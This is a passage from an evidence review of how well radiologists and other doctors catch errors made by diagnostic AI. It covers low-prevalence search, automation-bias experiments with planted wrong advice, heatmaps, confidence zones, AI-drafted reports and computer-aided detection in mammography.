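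Improvements to the system can also lower the catch rate. Developers will probably fix the easy errors first, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones a doctor would also make. And a doctor who has seen the system be right hundreds of times has good reason to look less hard. An eye-tracking experiment by Gommers and colleagues, reported by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, suggests where her attention might go. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With it, they looked longer at the lesions and covered less of the remaining breast, where a tumour the software left unmarked would be. Their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

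Trust also makes a doctor less likely to overturn correct outputs. If *c* and *w* fall in the same proportion, the doctor's check has a smaller effect, but whether it helps or harms doesn't change. The danger is that *c* falls faster than *w*, and only experiments that deliberately mix wrong advice with correct advice can show whether it does.

### How rarely the doctor meets a miss

A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, at 6 cancers per 1,000, will see about 30 cancers. A system with 90% sensitivity will miss three of them. If its specificity is 95%, those three will be among more than 4,700 mammograms that it cleared, or about one in 1,600. In North America, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened, the system would miss at most two cancers in the same number of mammograms.

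At that rate she can't learn from experience how good her checking is. If she catches two of the three one year and one the next, the difference is too small to show whether her checking got worse. She also may not hear about the ones she missed until the woman's next screening, or ever if the woman goes to another clinic.

People also seem to get worse at finding things when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, and his colleagues showed this with simulated baggage X-rays. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets that observers missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

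Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough to keep prevalence at about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be due to chance.

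The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers, though Evans and colleagues point out that one would expect this to make them less careful, not more. The sample was also small. With 15 misses out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from 19% to 44% (Wilson formula). Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a similar pattern in Sweden. The original screening readers had a sensitivity of 61%, while the study's readers, who worked through a list that was half cancers, reached 81% without AI. Different people read the images in the two settings, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

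People who search for something rare tend to stop sooner and to demand more evidence before they call an ambiguous shape a target. Evans and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work in which prevalence did not change radiologists' AUC. That suggests radiologists can still tell cancer from healthy tissue equally well when cancer is rare, but their threshold for calling it rises, so *c* and *w* fall together. This shift would hurt a radiologist whose job is to catch the cancers a system missed. Prevalence in the clinic experiment was about 1%. A radiologist reviewing mammograms that a system has already cleared is looking for something more than ten times rarer, and we can only guess how much worse she would do.

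Using software to sort the cases first doesn't help much. In an editorial quoted by Hall, Wolfe calculated that if software removed half the mammograms from a population with a prevalence of 0.4%, prevalence among the rest would rise only to 0.8%.

Psychologists have not found an easy remedy either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making observers slow down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of trials with many targets and immediate feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that paying people more for rare targets helps them find those targets, but that prevalence has a stronger effect than reward. A hospital could at least measure the problem. Evans and colleagues suggest slipping known cases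 into the normal workload as a routine audit. If those cases were cancers the software had missed, the audit would give an estimate of *c*.

### Who is right when they disagree

Doctors override an AI model when they disagree with it, so it helps to know who is usually right in those cases. In the skin-lesion comparison by Anriot and colleagues, the AI model had a specificity of 94% and physicians 65%. If their errors on benign lesions are independent, only the model is right on 32.9% of benign lesions (0.94 × 0.35) and only the physician on 3.9% (0.06 × 0.65). They therefore disagree on 36.8% of benign lesions, and the model is right in 89% of those disagreements. If they tend to raise false alarms on the same lesions, they will disagree less often, and the model will be right in an even larger share of the disagreements.

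A physician who knows this still has reason to overrule the model sometimes, because she doesn't know whether the lesion in front of her is benign. The same study implies sensitivities of about 70% for the model and 65% for physicians, and at those rates the model is right in only 56% of disagreements over cancers. If 10% of the lesions she sees are cancerous, then when she wants a biopsy and the model calls the lesion harmless, the model will be right about 15 times in 16. Many patients would accept a small skin biopsy when the chance of cancer is 1 in 16. She can estimate from the model's better record in disagreements how likely it is to be right, but her choice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

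Radiologists settled such disagreements by discussion in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women. The discussion determined whether a woman who had been flagged would be recalled. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that the radiologists recalled 14.2% of women flagged by only one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Of the women recalled, 3.4% in the first group and 22% in the second had cancer. That works out to about 5 cancers found per 1,000 women flagged by only one radiologist, and about 10 per 1,000 flagged only by the AI.

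The 22% partly reflects selection, since the radiologists who discussed the AI's flags recalled only the most suspicious. But the yield per flag was also twice as high, even without counting any cancers among the AI flags that the radiologists dismissed. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers worried about radiologists agreeing with the software too readily when it was wrong and too rarely when it was right. But about 99 in every 100 flags that only the AI raised led to no cancer diagnosis, so the radiologists were probably right to dismiss most of them.

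### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether radiologists do better when they see an AI system's predictions. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. For some patients a radiologist saw only the X-ray, and for others also the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The radiologist then gave a probability for each finding and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covered two broad findings, shadows in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

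The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 neural network that uses only the image. Its AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that optimally combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own estimate reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. When radiologists were shown the predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's and they took slightly longer, but they did not become more accurate on average.

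On average, the gains and losses from seeing the AI's prediction cancel out. Radiologists who saw it did better than those who did not when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, but worse when the prediction lay in the middle of the range. The extra information could not have made them do worse if they had used it correctly.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the prediction with their own view. In the model that fitted best, a radiologist's estimate after seeing the AI follows

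L(after) = 0.26 × [L(AI) − L(base rate)] + 0.88 × L(own),

where L is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), of each probability *p*, and the base rate is how common the finding is. A weight of 0.26 means that radiologists gave the AI's prediction much less influence than their own judgement. The other mistake lies in the bracket, which compares the AI's prediction with the base rate as if the radiologist had not yet looked at the X-ray.

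Suppose 20% of patients have a finding, a radiologist thinks one patient has a 30% chance of having it, and the AI's estimate is 40%. The formula raises her estimate to about 38%. But both estimates may rest on the same faint shadow, in which case she has counted it twice. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them.

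This fits the condition, with one complication. Where the AI was confident that a finding was absent, *e* was low, and the AI alone did better than radiologists who could see its prediction. Where the AI was uncertain, *e* was high, and radiologists did better than the AI, but they did best without seeing its prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. For lung shadows, they calculate that radiologists should handle only about half the cases, most of them unaided, even if a missed finding is extremely harmful.

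The experiment did not measure *c* and *w* directly, because radiologists received a probability rather than a verdict to accept or reject. It measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five chest radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues first released the paper in 2023, and the AI they tested is older. A current system would probably make fewer errors, leaving a doctor less to correct. It might also mark the suspicious area, which could make its errors easier to spot.

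### Which radiologists gained

If some radiologists are good at using AI, a hospital could assign the checking to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for such radiologists in data from 140 of the same radiologists, covering 15 findings. They measured error as the difference in percentage points between a radiologist's probability and the panel's. The effect of AI ranged from reducing one radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing another's by 1.3 points. Without AI, the radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

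Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain from AI. Skill did not predict it either when Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another, as the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Using the same patients for both measurements makes weaker radiologists appear to benefit most, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of unaided cases will usually do better on the next attempt, with or without AI. A senior radiologist is therefore not necessarily a good overseer, and a hospital would have to test its own staff to find out who is. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

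The size of the AI's error did predict the effect. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the panel's, but rose by 16.8 when the prediction was off by more than 80. Errors that large were very rare, occurring in 371 readings compared with 176,130 in the most accurate group. Averaged over all 15 findings, the radiologists did not reliably recognise the predictions they should have disregarded.

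### The case for a checker

The best argument for keeping the doctor is that she has information the system lacks. A persistent cough suggests that a shadow on a chest X-ray is pneumonia, and without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. CheXpert uses only the image, so it cannot take the cough into account. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, access to clinical history brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the expert panel's. The AI's predictions produced no such gain. The panel had also read the history, so this result shows that radiologists use it as experts do, not that the experts were right.

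A doctor might also prevent the worst errors even if she adds many small ones. Suppose that two of the 20 errors the system makes in 1,000 cases are gross, such as a large tumour scored as normal, and that each does 20 times as much harm as a minor error. The doctor catches both, along with 8 of the other 18, and makes 29 minor errors of her own. The number of errors rises from 20 to 39, as before, but if each minor error counts as one unit of harm, the total harm falls from 58 units to 39.

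A system's error rate can also jump, for instance after a hospital changes its scanners. If it rose to 30%, the same doctor would reduce the errors per 1,000 cases from 300 to 171. Counting errors alone, that benefit would outweigh the harm she does in normal times only if such periods covered more than about 13% of all cases, and good monitoring would end them much sooner.

How far this argument holds depends on whether doctors catch gross errors, and the analysis by Yu and colleagues gives mixed evidence on that. Radiologists shown a grossly wrong prediction did worse than they would have alone. But their error grew by only about 17 points when the AI's error was above 80, so they kept much of their own judgement, and many of them probably still ended up closer to the truth than the AI.

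Some researchers would use doctors only where the system is unsure. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI model shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a design that Verboom and colleagues tested on a dataset of 41,469 examinations. The AI makes the recall decision when it is confident, and two radiologists read the rest. The radiologists therefore read the mammograms where *e* is highest and skip thousands on which they could do little good. However, no radiologist reads the mammograms on which the system is confident but badly wrong.

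## Experiments in which doctors were given wrong AI advice

A good AI system makes too few errors in an ordinary clinic for researchers to study how doctors respond to them. In an experiment, researchers can show doctors more errors, either by inventing wrong advice or by collecting cases that a real system got wrong. They can then measure automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when it is wrong.

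### Planted categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard scale for grading findings on breast images, and the category guides the patient's next step in care. A 2 means benign, a 3 means probably benign, and a 4 means suspicious enough for a biopsy.

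The radiologists saw a suggested category with each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
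|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, resisted wrong AI suggestions more than twice as often as the beginners, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. But they still chose the wrong category more than half the time. Beginners were also the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, which in practice could send healthy women for more tests.

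The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have got right unaided. Those 12 may have been harder than the rest, although they would have to be far harder to explain a drop from 80% to 20%. A wrong category is also less serious than a missed cancer, and radiologists often disagree about whether a finding is category 2 or 3.

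The last column of the table is roughly the catch rate, and 100% minus the middle column is the wrong-override rate, which is 18% to 20%. If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, as the simulated system was, these rates would leave the inexperienced radiologists with errors in 38% of cases and the very experienced with errors in 29%. Only the very experienced group would therefore make fewer errors than the AI alone, and at the same rates no group would improve on an AI that was wrong in 10% of cases. Radiologists would probably override the AI less often if they only had to decide whether to recall a woman, because that choice leaves less room for disagreement than choosing between neighbouring categories.

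### Cancers that real software missed

Invented advice may contain errors that no real system would make. A team at the University of Nottingham avoided this problem by using the errors of a commercial product made by Lunit. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) is a conference summary of the study, and the full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with the software, which outlined every area it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

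Forty of the women had cancer. The software had marked 26 of these cancers and missed 14. It had also marked something in 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

| Median reader | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the 14 cancers the software missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity on the 14 healthy women it flagged | 21% | 39% |

Of the 14 women whose cancers the software missed, the median reader identified 10 without the software but only five or six with it. A second human reader would be less of a safeguard if both readers used the same software. If two readers made their mistakes independently, about 8% of these cancers would be missed by both without the software, and about 37% with it.

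The second row of the table shows, surprisingly, that readers became better at clearing women whom the software had wrongly flagged. The software's scores may explain this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software outlined three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the software, but only two did with the software. A score of 10 or 35 out of 100 counts as a false alarm in the study, but a reader could reasonably take it as a sign that there was little to worry about.

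Both rows could also reflect a general shift between the two rounds. In each group of cases, the readers recalled fewer women in the second round than in the first. Everyone read without AI first, so anything that made readers less inclined to recall women the second time would look like an effect of the software. The three radiologists tested by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, who also read without AI first, shifted in the same direction. If a general shift explained the whole 18-point change on the false alarms, and affected the missed cancers equally, it would account for more than half of the 32-point fall in sensitivity. Having half the readers start with the software would have separated the two explanations.

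The eye-tracking data give some reason to blame the software. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the Nottingham team as saying that the readers' visual search changed only on cases where the software was wrong. If their search had changed generally between rounds, it should also have changed on the 26 cancers that the software marked correctly.

However, the changes in gaze were small. On the cancers the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. This 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers using AI missed nearly half of the cancers they had found without it. Many readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The average fixation also shortened, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues link that change to the false alarms,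 whereas AuntMinnie links it to the missed cancers.

The study tested one product on only ten readers, who had little experience of reading with AI. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, an extremely high share. The 32-point fall is therefore a poor estimate of the fall in a screening clinic, even if the software caused all of it.

The Nottingham team advises manufacturers to focus on avoiding missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. It also advises them not to add more marks, since the median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. With a lower threshold, the AI would miss fewer cancers but add more marks, so achieving both aims would require a more accurate model.

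### When the software is mostly right

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found a more favourable result. Half of the 150 mammograms in their eye-tracking experiment came from women with cancer. With AI support, the twelve radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but both changes could be due to chance. Reading a mammogram took about 30 seconds with or without AI.

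AI changed where the radiologists looked only modestly. With it, they spent 5.4 seconds on the area of the lesion instead of 4.4, and their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. They did not look at the lesion any sooner. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is true if the software has marked the right place.

In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Jessie Gommers said that a low score probably reassured radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases. She warned that relying too much on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers, though she considered these fairly rare. The researchers in Nottingham had deliberately selected cancers for which such reassurance was wrong.

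The two studies' results are compatible. At the Nottingham rates, the radiologist who sees about 30 screening cancers a year, three of which the software misses, would find about two of those three alone and about one with AI. She would therefore miss roughly one more of them a year with the software. To make up for it, her sensitivity on the other 27 cancers would have to rise by about four percentage points. Gommers and colleagues measured a rise of 5.5 points over all cancers, so a gain of that size is plausible but not certain.

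In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane compares the Nottingham study with another that *Radiology* published a week later. In the second study, AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists. Pesapane argues that the results differ because of who was using the software. The choice of cases is a simpler explanation, because the 32-point fall applies only to cancers that the software missed, while a detection rate covers all cancers.

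The women who benefit from AI support are also different from the women it harms. If a programme finds one more cancer among the 27 but misses one among the three, the total stays the same, but a radiologist working alone would have diagnosed the woman whose cancer was missed.

### Experience and the kind of error

Experience seems to protect doctors better against false alarms than against misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans, reading each scan with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very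 experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

A false alarm gives the doctor a particular spot to examine, where a specialist can usually recognise a normal variation in an artery. When the software misses something, the doctor has to search the whole image without help. That may be why the Nottingham readers could dismiss false alarms but still missed cancers, despite their long experience.

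*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared early-stage trainee radiologists with advanced trainees who had completed a period in breast imaging. Misleading estimates nearly halved the early-stage trainees' accuracy on malignant cases. Some of their difficulty was unrelated to AI, since even with correct estimates they chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of these cases. The advanced trainees did about as well with misleading estimates as with correct ones. Wrong advice affected them less than it affected the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, perhaps because a risk estimate leaves the doctor to choose the category, whereas Dratsch's simulated product suggested one.

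Wrong advice from people can mislead doctors too. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians advice on chest X-rays and labelled it as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Inaccurate advice made the physicians less accurate whichever label it had. Some automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

### Faulty advice on skin lesions

In a similar dermatology experiment, reported in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues asked doctors to diagnose dermoscopy images, first alone and then with the output of a neural network. Good advice helped the least experienced doctors most. When the researchers altered the output to favour a wrong diagnosis, doctors at every level of experience, including experts, became less accurate.

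Showing doctors the probability of each possible diagnosis improved their accuracy more than showing them similar images with known diagnoses. Similar images let doctors judge for themselves, but they then have to work out what the images imply.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a system that named the features behind its diagnosis, such as an irregular pigment network, and showed where they were. Dermatologists were more confident and trusted the system more when they saw these explanations than when they saw its diagnosis alone, but their diagnoses were no more accurate. This is a poor result for oversight, because a dermatologist who trusts the system more is less likely to overrule it when it is wrong.

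### Do heatmaps help doctors catch errors?

Heatmaps serve the same purpose as the saliency maps in the Stanford study, but here the doctor sees them while making a diagnosis. In principle, a doctor can disregard the software's answer if the heatmap shows that it was based on a patch of healthy tissue.

Pesapane and colleagues tested the effect of wrong AI advice in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026), which AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes in detail. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category on a scale like BI-RADS. The radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before making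 their own decision in half of the altered cases, and afterwards in the other half. The table shows how often the wrong recommendations misled them.

| | AI shown first | AI shown after own reading |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| Recommendation and heatmap | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

With heatmaps, wrong recommendations misled the radiologists about half as often. The least experienced radiologists benefited most. When they saw the AI's recommendation first, the rate at which they were misled fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. On the mammograms with unaltered recommendations, accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps.

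The order of the three rounds weakens this result, as it does in Nottingham. The radiologists saw heatmaps only in the third round, after reading the same 200 mammograms twice, once with many wrong AI recommendations. By then they may have become more familiar with the images or more suspicious of the AI.

A bigger problem is that the researchers created the errors by changing the AI's recommendation, while the heatmap presumably still showed what the unaltered network had responded to. If the network found nothing suspicious and the researchers raised its category by one, the heatmap would have no clear hot spot to support the higher category, and an attentive radiologist could notice the mismatch. When a real network makes an error, the heatmap and the wrong answer come from the same calculation, so they will usually match. If the network misses a tumour, the heatmap will probably leave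 it uncoloured too.

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the simulated product displayed a heatmap that radiologists could switch on and off, according to RSNA, but they still followed most of the wrong suggestions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested errors closer to real ones by using predictions from actual models, which they had deliberately biased. Hospital clinicians who saw these predictions alongside case histories and chest X-rays became less accurate. Heatmaps did not significantly reduce this effect, even though they could highlight parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

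Other studies of explanations also give mixed results. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit, but it tested only four radiologists, who had already classified the same 200 cropped images of lesions twice without help. A cropped image shows where the lesion is, so the study could not test whether explanations help radiologists find a cancer that the software missed. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* varied how much explanation radiologists received for suggestions on 15 mammograms. Some also watched a video about the strengths of AI, its weaknesses, or both. Neither the explanations nor the videos did much to stop radiologists from following wrong suggestions.

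AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which marks on chest X-rays significantly helped doctors in internal and emergency medicine, but helped radiologists only slightly. The advice was correct, so the experiment shows that such explanations can help non-specialists use good advice, but it did not test whether they would notice bad advice.

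Pesapane warns trainees that a heatmap can make a wrong answer more convincing, and recommends treating the heatmap as a prompt to look again.

### Showing when the software is unsure

Dratsch told RSNA that showing doctors the system's confidence might reduce automation bias. A doctor could then focus on the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of this idea that researchers presented at the Radiological Society's meeting in December 2026. The software sorted mammograms into three zones, labelled as reliable positives, reliable negatives, and cases where radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Average sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 95% with the three zones, although the article's opening summary gives the last figure as 93%. The negative predictive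 value rose from 66.4% without AI to 94.6% with the zones.

These are large gains, but probably from a small study. The three sensitivities exactly match 37, 44 and 57 correct answers out of 60. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly. A real 33-point rise in sensitivity with unchanged specificity should noticeably increase the AUC, so either the radiologists also raised more false alarms or the study was too small to detect the difference.

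A negative predictive value of 66.4% also implies that a large share of the women had cancer, probably around half. In ordinary screening, a reader with the same sensitivity would have a negative predictive value above 99%. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said the method needs to be tested in larger reader studies and on more diverse groups of women.

Even in a larger study, average sensitivity would not show whether the zones help doctors catch errors. Some cancers will fall in the zone where the software labels its negative results reliable. A radiologist who sees that label may be less likely to find the cancer than if she had seen an ordinary low score. A useful study would report radiologists' sensitivity for the cancers in that zone.

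### Reading the image before seeing the advice

Many researchers advise doctors to form an opinion before looking at the AI's answer. Pesapane calls this the cheapest protection available. A doctor who has already searched the whole image without help should be less affected by what the software failed to mark.

His own experiment gives this advice little support. Wrong recommendations misled the radiologists in 65 of 180 cases when they saw the AI first, and in 61 of 180 when they had already made their own assessment. The difference is 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit. The two measures also differ slightly, because the second counts only cases in which a radiologist changed a correct first answer. In the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, doctors also made a diagnosis before they saw the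 faulty output, and many still changed it.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, saw the AI's output, and gave a reason for any change to their assessment. Some changed the category because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many did so because they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their level of confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A trainee who changes the category after noticing something she missed can still be using her own judgement, and helping her notice it is the purpose of a second opinion. A trainee who becomes more confident only because the software agrees with her has learned nothing new about the image, and she may be less willing to reconsider if both are wrong.

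If a radiologist writes down her opinion before she sees the AI's, the hospital can later tell which errors she would have avoided without the AI. But a full unaided reading followed by a look at the AI's result takes longer than either alone. Gommers told RSNA that her group is testing whether to show AI results as soon as a case opens or only when the radiologist asks for them.

### Reports that the software drafts

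Newer products draft a report for the radiologist to edit and sign. This changes the task from finding abnormalities to checking text. A finding missing from the draft is easy to overlook because the draft still reads like a complete report. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, assured text may increase automation bias by making the output seem more certain than it is, but found no study that tested this directly.

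*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) compared how three readers reported on 20 chest CT scans when they started from a standard template and when they started from a draft written by GPT-4. Half of the drafts contained one to three deliberate errors. With drafts, average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, and the number of clinically significant errors in the final reports did not differ significantly. The time saving is encouraging, but the study is weak evidence that the drafts are safe, because with three readers and ten faulty drafts it could have detected only a very large increase in errors.

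A study in routine practice supports the same conclusion. Morton, in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, reports that software drafting X-ray reports made documentation 15.5% more efficient at Northwestern University, with no loss of clinical accuracy. The researchers did not plant errors, so the result depends on how often this software was wrong and would not hold for a less accurate product.

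Yesil (December 2026) reported in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* that clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% for CT scans and 31% for chest X-rays when clinicians used drafts from Aidoc's First Read. The evaluation covered more than 20,000 images. Yesil doesn't say who paid for it, how the images were chosen, or whether the same clinicians worked with and without drafts. He also doesn't give the original rate of discrepancies, so a 45% fall could mean going from 10% of reports to 5.5%, or from 1% to 0.55%. Readers therefore can't tell whether the drafts caused the improvement or how many patients it would affect.

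Aidoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had given the chest X-ray version of First Read a breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up access to promising devices but does not authorise their sale. In the same announcement, the company listed automation bias among the known risks of software that drafts reports.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a competitor, gives more detail about its method. *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes the company's internal study of 237,905 examinations that radiologists had originally read without AI. Panels of radiologists reviewed a large random sample of the findings mentioned in the AI's drafts or the original reports, without knowing which had reported them. The models found about 40% more confirmed findings on average, and the company says the drafts contained serious errors no more often than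 the original reports.

This method gives a fair idea of what the software can add to unaided reports, although the company ran the study. The panels reviewed only findings in the draft or the original report, so the method can't detect anything missing from both. Because it compares drafts with finished reports, it also doesn't measure how many of the drafts' errors a radiologist would correct before signing.

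### From planted errors to daily practice

When researchers choose at random which AI suggestions to make wrong, they can be confident that the wrong suggestions caused any additional mistakes. Studies of routine care can rarely establish this, because real AI errors tend to occur on difficult images, where doctors would make more mistakes anyway. Experiments with planted errors therefore give good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experienced doctors. They also work well for comparing two displays of the AI's advice, as long as different doctors see the displays in different orders.

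These experiments are weak evidence of how often doctors are misled in practice. The AI was wrong in 30% of the main cases in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, at least 30% in the one by Pesapane and colleagues, and 47% in the Nottingham one. Missed cancers are far rarer in screening. Doctors who see errors every few cases may learn to distrust the software and so catch more errors than they would in a clinic. Doctors who use a product for years may also learn its weaknesses, though only slowly. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show which effect is larger, or whether doctors lose skill over time.

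How often doctors catch wrong advice also depends on the kind of error, so a catch rate measured on one mixture of errors may not apply to another. Pesapane and colleagues moved each altered recommendation by a single category so that it would seem plausible. Real errors include some that are more obvious, such as a low score for a large tumour, and others that are harder to catch because the tumour barely shows. An experiment that uses a product's real misses, as in Nottingham, is closer to practice, but the researchers there still chose which misses to include.

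Hospitals can collect some of the missing evidence themselves. In an editorial on the Nottingham study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna recommended regular local tests of the software. These would reveal new software errors but not whether radiologists catch them. Pesapane suggests logging every disagreement between doctor and software. Hospitals could then see how often doctors overrule the software and, with follow-up, who was right, but the log would omit cancers that both missed.

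A screening programme would need a very large number of mammograms to measure whether, in daily practice, AI makes radiologists less likely to find the cancers it misses. If the true effect were as large as in Nottingham, a fall from 71% to 39%, researchers would need about 34 such cancers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. This estimate uses the usual formula for comparing two percentages. If the software misses 0.6 cancers per 1,000 women, the programme would have to read about 57,000 mammograms with AI and another 57,000 without it, then follow all the women long enough to learn which had cancer.

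## Trials and observational studies in routine care

In Sweden's MASAI trial, radiologists read the mammograms of about 53,000 women with AI and of another 53,000 without it. The researchers then waited two years to see which women developed cancer. The results favour AI. They are also much better than those of an earlier kind of mammography software, which most American clinics were using before anyone knew whether it helped.

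### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram and leaves the decision to the radiologist. The FDA approved it in 1998, but few clinics used it until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay more for mammograms read with it. By 2008, radiologists used CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). The early evidence for CAD came from laboratory studies that counted how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms.

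Two large studies then used registry data to examine computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary practice. *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002 and compared results before and after seven of them introduced CAD. Lehman and colleagues compared digital mammograms read between 2003 and 2009, about 496,000 with CAD and 130,000 without it.

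| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues: sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Fenton and colleagues: specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
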